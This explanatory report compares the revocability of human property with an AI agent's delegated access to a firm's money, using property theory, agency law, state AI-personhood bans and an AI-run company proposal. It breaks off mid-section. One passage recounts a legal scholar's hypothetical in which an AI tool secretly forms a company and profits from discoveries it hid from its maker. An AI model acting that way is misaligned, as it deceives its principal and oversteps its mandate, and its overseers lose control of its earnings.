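# Is human property any less revocable than an AI system's delegated access?

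## Owning a thing and being allowed to use it

Most legal systems distinguish owning a thing from having permission to use it. A tenant lives in a flat that the landlord owns, and a bookkeeper pays bills with money that the company owns. AI systems that handle money for firms are mostly in the bookkeeper's position. A company gives an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) a password and a spending limit, but the company still owns the money. People who debate how much power AI systems could gain disagree about how much this distinction matters.

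One side argues that humans have the computers, the capital and most of the physical labor ("all the stuff", in one blunt version), while an AI system has only what somebody lends it and can take back. If that is right, humans set the limit on AI power. A system could manage a billion dollars and still be like a fund manager whose employer can fire them. The worry would then be that humans give up that limit, either by letting AI systems own things outright or by lending them so much that taking it back would do too much harm.

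The other side replies that human ownership is less secure than it feels, because property rights are "entries in government databases" backed by a state's force, and states have overridden many such entries. If that is right, human owners also depend on a kind of permission, granted by the state. People draw two different conclusions from this. Some conclude that delegated access might be a good base for power, since billionaires do well enough with holdings that a government could take away. Others conclude that human wealth is as easy to revoke as a password, so humans shouldn't count on it to keep them in charge (whether AI systems would respect human property rights is a separate question). The remark about databases can't establish either conclusion by itself, because it leaves out how hard the entries are to change and how often anyone changes them.

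### Title and control

This report uses *holding* as a neutral word for anything of value that a person, firm or AI system can use, whether by owning it or by permission. The *holder* is whoever can use it. *Title* is the legally recognised claim to own a thing. *Effective control* is the practical ability to use a thing and keep others from it, with or without title. *Delegated access* is the use of someone else's resources with their permission, and the *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

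The person who has title to a thing usually also controls it, so people rarely distinguish the two. If someone steals a bicycle, the thief controls it but the owner still has title.

The economist Yoram Barzel built a theory on the difference between two things economists call "property rights". *The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) defines economic rights as "the ability to enjoy a piece of property" and legal rights as what the state assigns to a person. Barzel treats economic rights as the end that people seek and legal rights as one means to it, so a person has fewer economic rights over a thing that thieves can easily take, even if that person legally owns it. *Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) stresses how far this departs from older economic definitions, which were still partly legal, whereas Barzel's concerns what people "believe they can do".

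Barzel and Allen (2023) give a later, more exact version in *Economic Property Rights*. They define an economic right as a person's "ability (in expected terms) to exercise a choice" over a thing, and a legal right as the person's "authority under the law" to exercise it. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones, but they are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them. A thief can use the loot without any legal right to it, and a robber may spoil the walk of someone who has every legal right to be in Central Park at eleven at night. Squatters are less secure than legal owners because, Barzel and Allen argue, they can expect less protection from the police and courts, not because they lack a deed.

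The phrase "in expected terms" means that the strength of a right is a probability. Barzel and Allen write it as $b^n_{jr}$, the chance that person $n$ can carry out choice $r$ over attribute $j$ of a thing. Almost nobody has a perfect right, where $b = 1$, because other people and nature interfere. A right can also be incomplete, meaning that one person has only some of the possible choices. For example, people call a credit card "my card", but the bank limits what they can spend with it and restricts them from selling it.

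The notation fits an AI agent quite well. For the money in a firm's account, a row might cover four choices: paying an approved supplier, paying somebody else, pledging the money for a loan, and closing the account. With invented figures, the firm's row might be (0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.99) and its agent's row (0.98, 0, 0, 0). The agent's position is nearly as strong as the owner's for paying an approved supplier, but it can't make any of the other three choices.

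Those zeros are correct only if the firm's controls work. Barzel and Allen describe employees who print their Christmas letters on the office copier. The firm owns the copier and never agreed to this, but stopping it would cost too much, so the employees have a small economic right in the machine. Likewise, an agent that could persuade a manager to approve a new supplier would have a second entry above zero, even if its formal permissions stayed the same. On Barzel's view, an AI system's holding should be measured by what it can expect to get done, which may be more than anyone meant to lend it.

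Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, argues that what Barzel calls an economic right is only possession, and that calling it a right is misleading. For Hodgson, property requires a public authority that recognises the claim. People obey the law partly because they think it legitimate, and a theory based only on control will miss this. Title also lets an owner pledge a house as security for a loan. Control alone isn't enough for that, since nobody will lend against a password to someone else's account. Hodgson's objection to the word "right" seems fair, but he draws the same distinction as Barzel between having a thing and having a recognised claim to it, and disagrees mainly about how much the claim explains. "Title" and "effective control" are neutral terms for that distinction.

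### Three ways to lose the use of a thing

*Revocation* is an act by someone other than the holder that ends the holder's use of a holding, such as a court order, a changed password or a theft. A flood isn't revocation, although it weakens a right in Barzel and Allen's sense just as a burglar does. A *revoker* is anyone who can bring about revocation, alone or by acting with others.

A *freeze* is a bar on using a holding that leaves title where it was. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, calls this "blocking". When OFAC blocks a person's property, the bar on transfers and dealings applies at once. The property is frozen, "not seized", so the owner keeps title but needs OFAC's authorisation to exercise the ordinary powers of ownership. OFAC defines property very broadly, including savings accounts, stocks and real estate. In Barzel's terms, the blocked owner keeps the legal right but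 loses most of the economic one.

*Expropriation* goes further, because the state takes the title itself, with or without compensation. This can't happen to an AI agent with delegated access, because it has no title to take. When a firm cancels its agent's password, the agent can no longer use the account and has no claim left, whereas the owner of a frozen account still owns the money. How much the owner's claim is worth depends on the *remedy*, meaning what the owner can get from a court or other body after a wrongful revocation.

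### A homeowner and a paying agent

Suppose a person owns a house, a bank deposit and some shares, and an AI agent pays a firm's suppliers. The agent logs in to the firm's bank and the suppliers' payment websites, and it runs on computers that the firm rents from a cloud company.

Firms have begun to try agents of this kind. In July, Grant (2026) described the first live purchase between businesses by an AI agent in Greater China. The agent, run by the payments company LianLian with support from Visa, compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, all within spending and approval limits that people had set. In October, BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a pilot in which agents start and finish approved invoice payments through supplier portals. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reported it as the first live pilot of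 its kind. Demand is still modest. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), in the trade publication PYMNTS, cited a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses in which 21% wanted AI from their financial institution to pay bills or invoices, while 31% wanted it to track expenses and bills.

An earlier PYMNTS article, *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026), argues mainly that none of this requires the agent to own money. The company's treasury keeps the cash in one place, and the agent gets authority to create obligations that the company has approved in advance. Controls identify the agent and set how much it may spend, whom it may pay and for what purpose. A manager can use each control to revoke part of the agent's access without switching the agent off, for example by lowering the spending limit or removing a supplier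 from the approved list.

The table below lists who could stop the use of each holding tomorrow. It leaves out slow routes such as a new tax or a lawsuit that has just begun.

| Holding | Who could stop the use tomorrow | What the holder would still have |
|---|---|---|
| The person's house | Officers with a court order already in hand; a government that blocks the person's property (it could at least stop a sale); an intruder who changes the locks | Title, unless the court or state has moved it |
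| The person's bank deposit | The bank; a court; a government; a thief with the password | After a freeze, title to the money; after a theft, a claim against the thief and perhaps the bank |
| The person's shares | The broker; a court; a government; a thief with the password | After a freeze, title to the shares; after a theft, a claim to get them back |
| The agent's bank login | The firm's managers; the bank; any court or government that can freeze the firm's account; an intruder who changes the password | Nothing (the firm keeps the money) |
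| The agent's entry to supplier portals | The firm's managers; the company that runs the portal | Nothing |
| The agent's rented computers | The firm's managers; the cloud company; a court or government acting against either | Nothing |

The portal row is based on a PYMNTS report that Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before admitting it to a supplier portal. A company on the supplier's side can therefore keep the agent out even when the paying firm wants it in.

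The two halves of the table look more alike than the slogan about humans owning everything suggests. A bank, a court or a government can interrupt the person's use of a deposit about as fast as it can interrupt the agent's use of a login. But more people can stop the agent, because anyone who can freeze the firm's account can thereby stop the agent from paying out of it, and the firm's own managers can stop the agent as well. So the agent's access to that money can't be more secure than the firm's, although it could be more secure than the firm intends, which is the copier problem again. Most people also have no legal power to change the homeowner's rights, an immunity that the agent lacks.

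### What "revocable" can mean

The claim that humans can always withdraw an AI system's permission conflates three questions, as does the reply that governments can always take human property.

The firm can nearly always legally revoke the paying agent's holding, whenever it likes and without owing the agent a reason. Whether someone can legally take a house from its owner depends on who wants to take it and on what grounds.

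Whether someone can revoke property or access in practice depends on the tools available, how fast they work, and how much expense or disruption revoking would cause. The answer can differ from the legal one in both directions. A burglar can empty a house without any right to. A firm may have every right to cut off its agent, but doing so could disrupt its business if nobody on the staff remembers how to pay two hundred suppliers by the end of the month.

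Two holdings can be equally easy to revoke but be revoked at very different rates. Suppose a bank can freeze any deposit within an hour, and does so to one customer in ten thousand each year. Suppose a firm can also cut off a paying agent within an hour, and that firms do this to one agent in five each year. With these invented figures, an agent is two thousand times as likely as a bank customer to lose access in a given year.

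Barzel and Allen's probability doesn't separate the last two questions. A strength of 0.9999 could describe a holding that nobody can take, or one that anybody at the bank could freeze but nobody has had a reason to. The difference hardly matters for predicting next year under ordinary conditions, but it matters a great deal once conditions change, because a revoker's reasons can change overnight, while the physical or legal obstacles to taking a holding may not.

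"Humans own everything" mainly answers the legal question, and "entries in government databases" mainly answers the practical one. Neither addresses frequency, but most people's confidence in their savings probably rests on it, since they have never had an account frozen and don't know anyone who has. The legal question comes first, because the strongest claim for human ownership is that law gives an owner something that no amount of permission can. Practice comes next, then frequency.

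## The case that ownership is different in kind

The legal case for a difference in kind concerns who can change another's rights. Almost nothing that another private person says or does can take away an owner's title, whereas a company can end a bookkeeper's authority to spend its money even if it promised to leave that authority in place for a year.

### Rights, powers and immunities

The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld supplied the vocabulary for this point in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Hohfeld thought lawyers used "right" for several different things and often reasoned badly as a result. The article sorts legal relations into four pairs, each describing a single relation between two people from both sides.

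| One person has | The other person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A right | A duty | A homeowner has a right that the neighbour stay out, so the neighbour has a duty to stay out |
| A privilege | No right | A homeowner invites a guest in, so the guest may be there and the homeowner has no right, for now, that the guest stay out |
| A power | A liability | A company can end its bookkeeper's authority by saying so, so the bookkeeper is under a liability to lose it |
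| An immunity | A disability | A neighbour can't transfer the homeowner's title, so the homeowner has an immunity and the neighbour a disability |

"Liability" in this sense means that somebody else can change a person's legal position, not that the person owes money. Someone who offers to sell a car is under a liability, because the buyer can turn the offer into a contract by accepting it.

A person has a *legal immunity* when another person has no legal power to change their rights. Hohfeld's example is a landowner, X, who can transfer the land to Y, while Y can't transfer it to anyone. If Y forges a deed, the deed is void. If Y moves in by force, Y has violated X's right, but X still has title and can ask a court to remove Y. The immunity has at least one exception, adverse possession, under which a squatter who occupies land openly for long enough (often ten years or more) can acquire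 the title.

The bookkeeper has some immunity too, since a stranger can't cancel the authority that the company gave, just as a stranger can't cancel a deed. But one private person, the principal, can always end the bookkeeper's authority at will, while normally no private person can end an owner's title that way.

Hohfeld noted two situations in which a landowner loses the immunity against having someone else sell the land. A sheriff with a court order to sell it for the owner's debts has a power over the owner's title, and so does an agent whom the owner has appointed to sell it. Other kinds of delegation work like the agent's appointment. A company that authorises someone to pay its suppliers gives that person power over its money and is bound by payments made within that authority. But the company can revoke the authority, and the agent has no power to keep it.

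### Why ownership has no end date

Immunity explains why a neighbour can't end someone's ownership, but a holding that neighbours can't end could still expire by itself. In the essay *Ownership* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré lists eleven "incidents", the rights and burdens that an owner typically has in a mature legal system. Three of them directly affect how long a holding lasts.

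Honoré lists the right to security among the features of ownership. An owner who stays solvent can expect to remain the owner for as long as they like, because ownership normally passes only with the owner's consent. Honoré describes this as an immunity from expropriation, applying Hohfeld's idea to the whole of a person's title. Another feature is the absence of term. Ownership has no end date, whereas a lease does, even if that date is 999 years away. A third is transmissibility, which means the holding can pass to the owner's successors at death, and then to theirs, so a family can keep a farm for two centuries without asking anyone to renew their title.

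An agent's authority normally has none of these features. The principal can end it, it often has an expiry date, and it ends when the agent dies. For an AI system, the nearest thing to an heir would be the newer model that replaces it, but the firm, not the old model, decides whether the new one gets the old one's login.

Another of Honoré's incidents is that ownership is residuary, so when a lesser interest in a thing ends, the rights return to the owner. A landlord gets the flat back when the lease expires, and a firm recovers full use of its account when it cancels an agent's access. A further incident is liability to "execution", which means creditors can have a court seize an owner's property for unpaid debts. Honoré therefore never treated ownership as protection against everyone. The claim is that if owners pay their debts, no other private person can take their property at will.

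### Tickets that the seller can cancel

Many people pay for access, and someone might argue that payment should make that access hard to withdraw. English and American courts have considered this question in cases involving racegoers.

In *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), Wood had bought a one-guinea ticket to the grandstand and enclosure at Doncaster races. The steward told Wood to leave because of alleged malpractice at an earlier meeting. Wood refused, and Leadbitter, acting on the steward's orders, put Wood out without returning the guinea. Wood sued for assault and false imprisonment, but the Court of Exchequer held that Wood had no right to be there at the moment of removal. The ticket was a licence, which in the words of an older judgment "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". The landowner could withdraw the licence at any time, and once it was withdrawn Wood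 was a trespasser.

The court recognised an exception for a licence that comes with an interest in property. If a landowner lets someone hunt in a park and carry away the deer, the permission to hunt is a licence, but the right to take the deer is a grant of property. The landowner can't let the hunter kill the deer and then cancel the permission to collect it. Wood owned nothing inside the racecourse, so the exception didn't apply to him.

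The US Supreme Court reached the same result in *Marrone v Washington Jockey Club* (1913). Officials at the Bennings track in Washington kept Marrone out after he bought a ticket, and again the next day, just after he dropped his ticket into the box. They accused him of drugging a horse. Justice Holmes accepted that the ticket made a contract, but held that a contract "binds the person of the maker but does not create an interest" in the property. Marrone could therefore sue the club for breach, but he could not insist on going in.

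So a licence-holder who has paid in full can still be kept out, even with a good claim for damages. An owner locked out of a house can usually get the house back and doesn't have to settle for its price.

English courts have since weakened the rule. In *Hurst v Picture Theatres* (1915), the Court of Appeal upheld £150 in damages for a cinemagoer whom staff had removed in the mistaken belief that he hadn't paid. In *Verrall v Great Yarmouth Borough Council* (1980), it went further and made a council honour a contract to hire out a hall for a political party's conference, after a newly elected majority had tried to cancel. A licence can come close to property when a court is willing to enforce the promise itself, so the line between ownership and permission is less sharp than it was in *Wood*. But the cinemagoer and the party both had a contract, and only a legal person can make an enforceable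 contract.

### Authority that ends on notice

The rule is stricter for agents than for ticket-holders. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, although outsiders who don't know about it can sometimes still hold the principal to the agent's acts.

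Suppose a firm promises a human purchasing agent twelve months of authority and withdraws it in March. The agent can't lawfully buy anything for the firm in April. The agent may be able to recover nine months' lost pay, but a court won't treat the authority as if it had continued, because an agent acts for the principal and under the principal's control, and it would be odd to force someone to keep a representative they no longer want.

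That reason no longer applies when the power exists for somebody else's benefit, and section 3.12 makes an exception for this. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell a machine if the borrower stops repaying a loan. If the borrower could cancel the power on the day of default, it would be worthless as security. The borrower therefore can't revoke the power unless the two have agreed otherwise, and it normally lasts until the debt is gone. Lawyers call this a "power given as security". It resembles agency, but the lender uses it to protect itself.

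An AI system can't hold such a power for itself, because nobody can owe it a debt, but it could exercise one for a lender. If a bank used an AI system to decide when to sell borrowers' machines, a borrower would have no legal way to withdraw the system's access, though the bank could replace the system at any time. A property's owner can therefore be unable to revoke delegated access, as long as another person holds the power.

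### An AI system has less than a dismissed agent

The human agent in the example loses the authority but keeps a claim for lost pay. An AI system whose owner cancels its access has no claim, because it isn't a party to any contract and can't sue. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense, so an AI system's legal position is closer to a cash machine's than to a bookkeeper's. The word "agent" in "AI agent" is a technical term from computing.

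An AI system also can't build up property of its own while it works. Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues this from accession, an old doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of something prominently connected with it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on money in escrow belongs to whoever owns the money.

In a deliberately hard example, Fagan imagines a company called Parent that builds an AI tool, Orphan AI, to search patent databases for gaps between inventions, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the tool sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on discoveries it never reported. Fagan points out that the tool couldn't do this lawfully, since American corporations need human directors. Even if the law changed to allow it, Fagan argues, Parent would still have the better claim to the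 proceeds, because Orphan AI depends entirely on Parent having made it.

The comparison with calves is imperfect. A calf needs its mother, whereas an autonomous AI system might run indefinitely and have nothing obvious in common with its maker. Fagan quotes Hume's remark that one part of a compound thing may count for more "because its existence is more separate and independent", which could support giving the proceeds to Orphan. Fagan settles the matter by looking at incentives. If a tool would be worth 100 to its maker and costs 91 to build, an expected 10% chance of losing it reduces its expected value to 90, and a rational maker won't build it. Letting tools keep what they earn would discourage people from making them in much the same way. This is an argument about what courts should do. No court seems to have faced a case like Orphan's, but his argument fits the rules that courts already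 apply to animals, crops and money.

Accession works only if someone can trace the system to an owner. For an untraceable system, Fagan would divide the cases by location. If the system sits on a firm's private servers, the firm should own it. If it runs on a large cloud service, the first person to gain decrypted access should own it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal after catching it. Governments could pay bounties when the system isn't worth the effort of capturing. In both cases the owner is a person or a firm, never the system. But Fagan's rule for the cloud implies that until somebody breaks the encryption, the system effectively controls its earnings and no human can revoke that control. Legal title would entitle someone to the money but wouldn't get it back.

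Company law may also have a gap. A person could form a limited liability company (LLC), bind it by agreement to follow an AI system's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Under the uniform act that many states use as a model, an LLC with no members dissolves after 90 days. But Fagan, drawing on work by the law professor Shawn Bayern, notes that the founders may be able to waive this. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. It is uncertain whether such a company could lawfully continue for years.

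### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have written the default into statute, beginning with Idaho in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, the Idaho bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, brothels staffed by robots, and trees that own themselves. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars personhood for artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Legislators put it in the chapter on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, which is consistent with the point about remedies. The 2026 edition has the same text, so the law is still in force.

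North Dakota followed in 2023, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) lists its law among those that states have enacted. Utah's law took effect on 1 May 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, weather or plants. The law defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so an agency couldn't get round the ban by giving an AI system the status of a corporation. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has asked a court to strike the law down. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face", and the case was still pending in June.

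Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

None of these laws took property away from AI systems, because AI systems had none. Kalantry (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that no court has granted an AI system personhood. If a court struck down Utah's law, AI systems there would still own nothing. The laws mainly stop judges and officials from changing the default on their own, and a later legislature could repeal them.

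The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems recognition as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generates or manages would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The bill's main purpose is to stop people from escaping blame. News From The States describes it as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence.

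The Ohio clause has two weaknesses. It doesn't settle which company gets the assets when, as often happens, different companies develop, deploy and operate the system. And although a legislature can refuse to recognise an AI system's control of an account, that doesn't remove the control, so if the system has the only working password, somebody still has to get it back.

The bill probably won't pass this year. Its sponsor introduced it in September 2025 (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to agree on AI rules before their December deadline. If the bill hasn't passed by the end of the two-year session, it will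 lapse, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

### A company that AI systems would run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a lawful way for AI systems to use property without being its ultimate owners. An "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person like an ordinary company, able to hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run it, and identifiable humans, named in a public record, would own it.

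Arbel and colleagues mainly want to identify who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A single request might set off dozens of short-lived copies of several models, and most of the copies are gone by the time anyone investigates. The A-corp would give them one lasting legal identity. The human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and anything signed with the key would count as the company's act. The manager could issue and withdraw weaker "tokens" for other systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to guard the company's assets because an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The threat of damages would then give managers a reason to obey the law.

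In terms of title, the A-corp changes less than its name suggests. The company would own the property, humans would own the company, and the AI manager would still be using other people's resources with their permission. (Goldstein and Salib have also argued for giving AI systems property rights of their own as a safety measure, which is a much bigger step.)

It changes control a lot. The paying agent described earlier can pay approved suppliers and do almost nothing else, whereas an AI system with an A-corp's main key could spend the assets as it liked, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. Humans would also find it harder to take the property back directly, because shareholders don't own a company's assets, even if they own every share. The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), where a man had transferred his timber to a company he owned but kept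 the insurance in his own name. When the timber burned, he couldn't claim, because it belonged to the company. If A-corps followed ordinary company law, the human owners would have to replace the manager, or wind the company up and pay its creditors first. They could probably still do either whenever they wanted, but both are slower than cancelling a password, and replacing the manager would achieve little unless the old key stopped working.

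Existing and proposed laws differ in how they would treat the A-corp. Utah's ban covers personhood for AI itself, so it might not apply to a company with human owners. Ohio's bill would block the A-corp by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a company. Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires directors to be natural persons.

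### The owner against the state

The main objection to the argument so far, which has been about private people, is that an owner's immunity holds against neighbours but not against the state. People who call property "entries in government databases" have the state in mind as the revoker. A legislature can tax a house, a city can condemn it (force the owner to sell it for a public use), and prosecutors can ask a court to order its forfeiture because of its connection with a crime. In Hohfeld's terms, the owner is under a liability to each of these powers, just as a bookkeeper is to the company's power.

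The objection is correct but limited, and Honoré accepted it. He thought ownership could survive a state power to expropriate, provided the power was limited and the state paid adequate compensation. But he thought a general power to take anything from anyone would destroy ownership as people know it, even if the state always paid.

Constitutions are meant to limit the state's power to take property. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of property without due process of law, or take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court has applied both limits to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Due process generally means notice and a hearing before a neutral decision-maker, though for some kinds of property the hearing can come after the seizure. For houses it normally has to come first, as the Court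 held in *United States v James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), a case in which federal agents had seized a home in Hawaii without warning the owner. Just compensation usually means market value.

These limits give the owner a weaker protection than immunity against losing the house. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) called it a "liability rule", under which someone may take a thing without the owner's consent but must pay a price set by a court or other public body. The owner has what they called a "property rule" against a neighbour, who has to persuade the owner to sell. An AI system has neither protection against its principal. The firm doesn't need the system's consent to revoke access, and owes it no money or hearing.

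Taxation and forfeiture are harder for defenders of ownership, because the state pays nothing for what it takes, but courts have set some outer limits. In *Tyler v Hennepin County* (2023), a Minnesota county had sold a woman's flat for $40,000 to collect a tax debt of about $15,000, and kept the difference. The Supreme Court held unanimously that she had a claim to the $25,000 surplus. In *Timbs v Indiana* (2019), the state wanted to forfeit a $42,000 Land Rover over a drug offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states, and the owner eventually got the car back. Neither case stops a legislature from raising taxes, but in both, owners used a court to undo what a government did to them, which no AI system can do when its principal cuts it off.

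A government can also lend its power to take property to a private company, which weakens the owner's immunity against neighbours as well. In *Kelo v City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Connecticut city could condemn homes for a private development plan because economic growth was a public use. *Leaked bill could allow Ohio data centers to seize land* (Trau, 2026) reported in November on a draft that could give data centres this power, shortly after Ohio voters had rejected them in every local ballot measure on the subject. If the draft became law, an Ohio homeowner could lose land to a private firm without agreeing to sell. The firm would have to pay for the land, and the homeowner could still go to court with a fairly good precedent. In *City of Norwood v Horney* (2006), the Ohio Supreme Court held that economic benefit alone doesn't count as a public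 use under the state constitution.

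## The case that ownership is also a revocable permission

The judges who protected owners in the court cases so far worked for the state, although the state appears in those cases as an outsider that sometimes interferes with property. This suggests a deeper objection, that ownership may consist only of things officials do because the law tells them to, such as removing trespassers and enforcing debts. Title would then be a standing instruction to officials, and whoever can give an instruction can normally change it.

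### Borrowed public power

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that when a government protects property, it leaves the owner alone and forces everyone else to keep off the owner's things unless the owner consents. Hale pointed out that this goes well beyond preventing violence. The police will remove someone who quietly spends a week in an empty holiday cottage, even if that person hasn't attacked anybody.

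The owner decides whether this duty to keep off applies. In Hale's example, five cents buys legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. A person with no property may not eat food or farm land that other people own, so they have to work on some owner's terms. Hale therefore saw an owner as someone who directs a small part of the state's force. He argued that a law moving control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would "merely transfer the constraining power to a different set of persons".

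The philosopher Morris Cohen reached a similar view in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927). Roman lawyers separated *dominium*, a person's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Cohen thought *dominium* always brings some *imperium*, because property law directly helps an owner only to exclude others. Anyone who needs the thing must do what the owner wants, as Jacob had to work for Laban to marry Laban's daughters. Cohen also compared owners to tax collectors. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6% return, it gives the company a share of what other people will produce.

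Neither Hale nor Cohen meant this as an argument for abolishing property. But people who delegate a power can usually take it back, as a company can with its bookkeeper. If owners use delegated public power, a homeowner's position resembles the paying agent's, with the legislature in place of the firm's managers.

In *The myth of ownership*, Murphy and Nagel (2002) apply a similar idea to tax, calling private property "a legal convention, defined in part by the tax system". Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and owes $30,000 in tax. On Murphy and Nagel's view, the worker was never entitled to the full $100,000, since nobody could have earned it without the courts, currency and contract law that taxes pay for. Most people would instead say the government takes $30,000 of the worker's money. If Murphy and Nagel are right, a government that raises the rate to 40% hasn't taken anything the worker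 already owned, and the change is closer to a firm lowering its agent's spending limit.

*Misled by Property*, a reply to Murphy and Nagel, argues that equating taxation with expropriation is a conceptual mistake. The two also differ in practice, because a tax bill normally creates a debt and the taxpayer chooses what to sell or save to pay it, whereas expropriation takes a particular asset, such as a house.

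Under Hale's account, the owner and the agent also differ, because an owner can give other people access and take it away, with the state's help. The firm in the running example can do this with its bank account, but its agent can't. So even if title is a permission, the agent's permission depends on the firm's.

### Facts that exist because people accept them

The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, offers a more general version of the argument. A twenty-dollar bill is money because people collectively treat it as money, not because of its physics or chemistry. Searle also imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. After it decays into a line of stones, people still stay out, but only because they recognise the stones as a boundary they aren't supposed to cross.

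Searle first thought each such status had to attach to a physical object, then changed his mind. Money needs only a system of recorded numbers, in which a purchase lowers the buyer's number and raises the seller's. He compares this to blindfold chess, where the players need no board or pieces as long as they keep track of the positions.

Searle distinguishes property rights from the database entries that represent them, a point the philosopher Barry Smith had pressed on him in an exchange, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003). Smith argued that a mark on a bank's disk records money but isn't itself money, just as an IOU records a debt. If the IOU burns, the debtor still owes the sum. A person who can change a record may therefore be unable to change the right, so for each of the homeowner's holdings it helps to ask who can change the record and who can change the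 right.

### The deposit

In *Foley v Hill* (1848), the House of Lords decided that a customer's deposit becomes the bank's own money, not money held on trust, and that the bank owes the customer an equal sum. A later English judge, quoted in Alexi's *The law of banking and larceny*, said that "the only person who has money in a bank is a banker". The depositor has title to a debt, which is property, but its value depends on the bank paying.

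In *Citizens Bank of Maryland v. Strumpf* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a bank could temporarily block withdrawals from a bankrupt customer's account. Strumpf had filed for bankruptcy while in default on a loan from the bank where he kept his checking account. The bank refused any withdrawal that would leave less in the account than he owed. Bankruptcy law forbids creditors to take control of a debtor's property, and Strumpf said the bank had done so. The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that an account is "nothing more or less than a promise to pay", so the bank had taken nothing from him and had only temporarily refused to keep its promise.

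Some critics of banks conclude that a deposit is only a kind of access. The Daily Economy's *My Bank Froze 'My' Account* quotes the bitcoin writer Knut Svanholm, who compares a bank account to a digital wallet with three keyholders (the customer, the bank and the state), any two of whom can move the money. The comparison also accounts for the customer's power over the bank, since the customer and a court can make an unwilling bank pay, just as the bank and the state can seize a deposit without the customer's consent.

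The law is on the customer's side more than the critics suggest. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Philipp argued that the bank should have refused to make the payments. The Court held unanimously that if an account is in credit, the bank must promptly carry out the customer's own instruction, however unwise, unless the two have agreed otherwise. The bank acts as the customer's agent when it pays, so in that part of the relationship the customer is the principal. (Banks do write exceptions into their terms, and legislatures add others.)

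The record is the bank's ledger. The bank can lawfully change it on the customer's instruction, under the terms of the account, or when a statute or court order requires it. If the bank changes a balance without that authority, it still owes the customer the original amount.

*Philipp* also left in place a different rule for payments that a customer's agent orders. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer, it must make inquiries before paying. A bank may therefore have to obey a firm's foolish instruction but question a suspicious one from the firm's agent. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning seems to apply to an AI system, whose authority to pay also comes from the firm.

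### The shares

An American investor who buys shares through a broker usually doesn't appear in the company's list of shareholders. By the early 1970s, trading had grown too fast for clerks to re-register every sale, so brokers and banks began to leave shares with a central depository, the Depository Trust Company (DTC). More than 800 of them have accounts there, according to a 2015 opinion from the Delaware Courts. DTC holds the shares in bulk, and the company lists them all under one name, Cede & Co. DTC records how many shares each broker has, but only the broker records how many belong to a particular customer.

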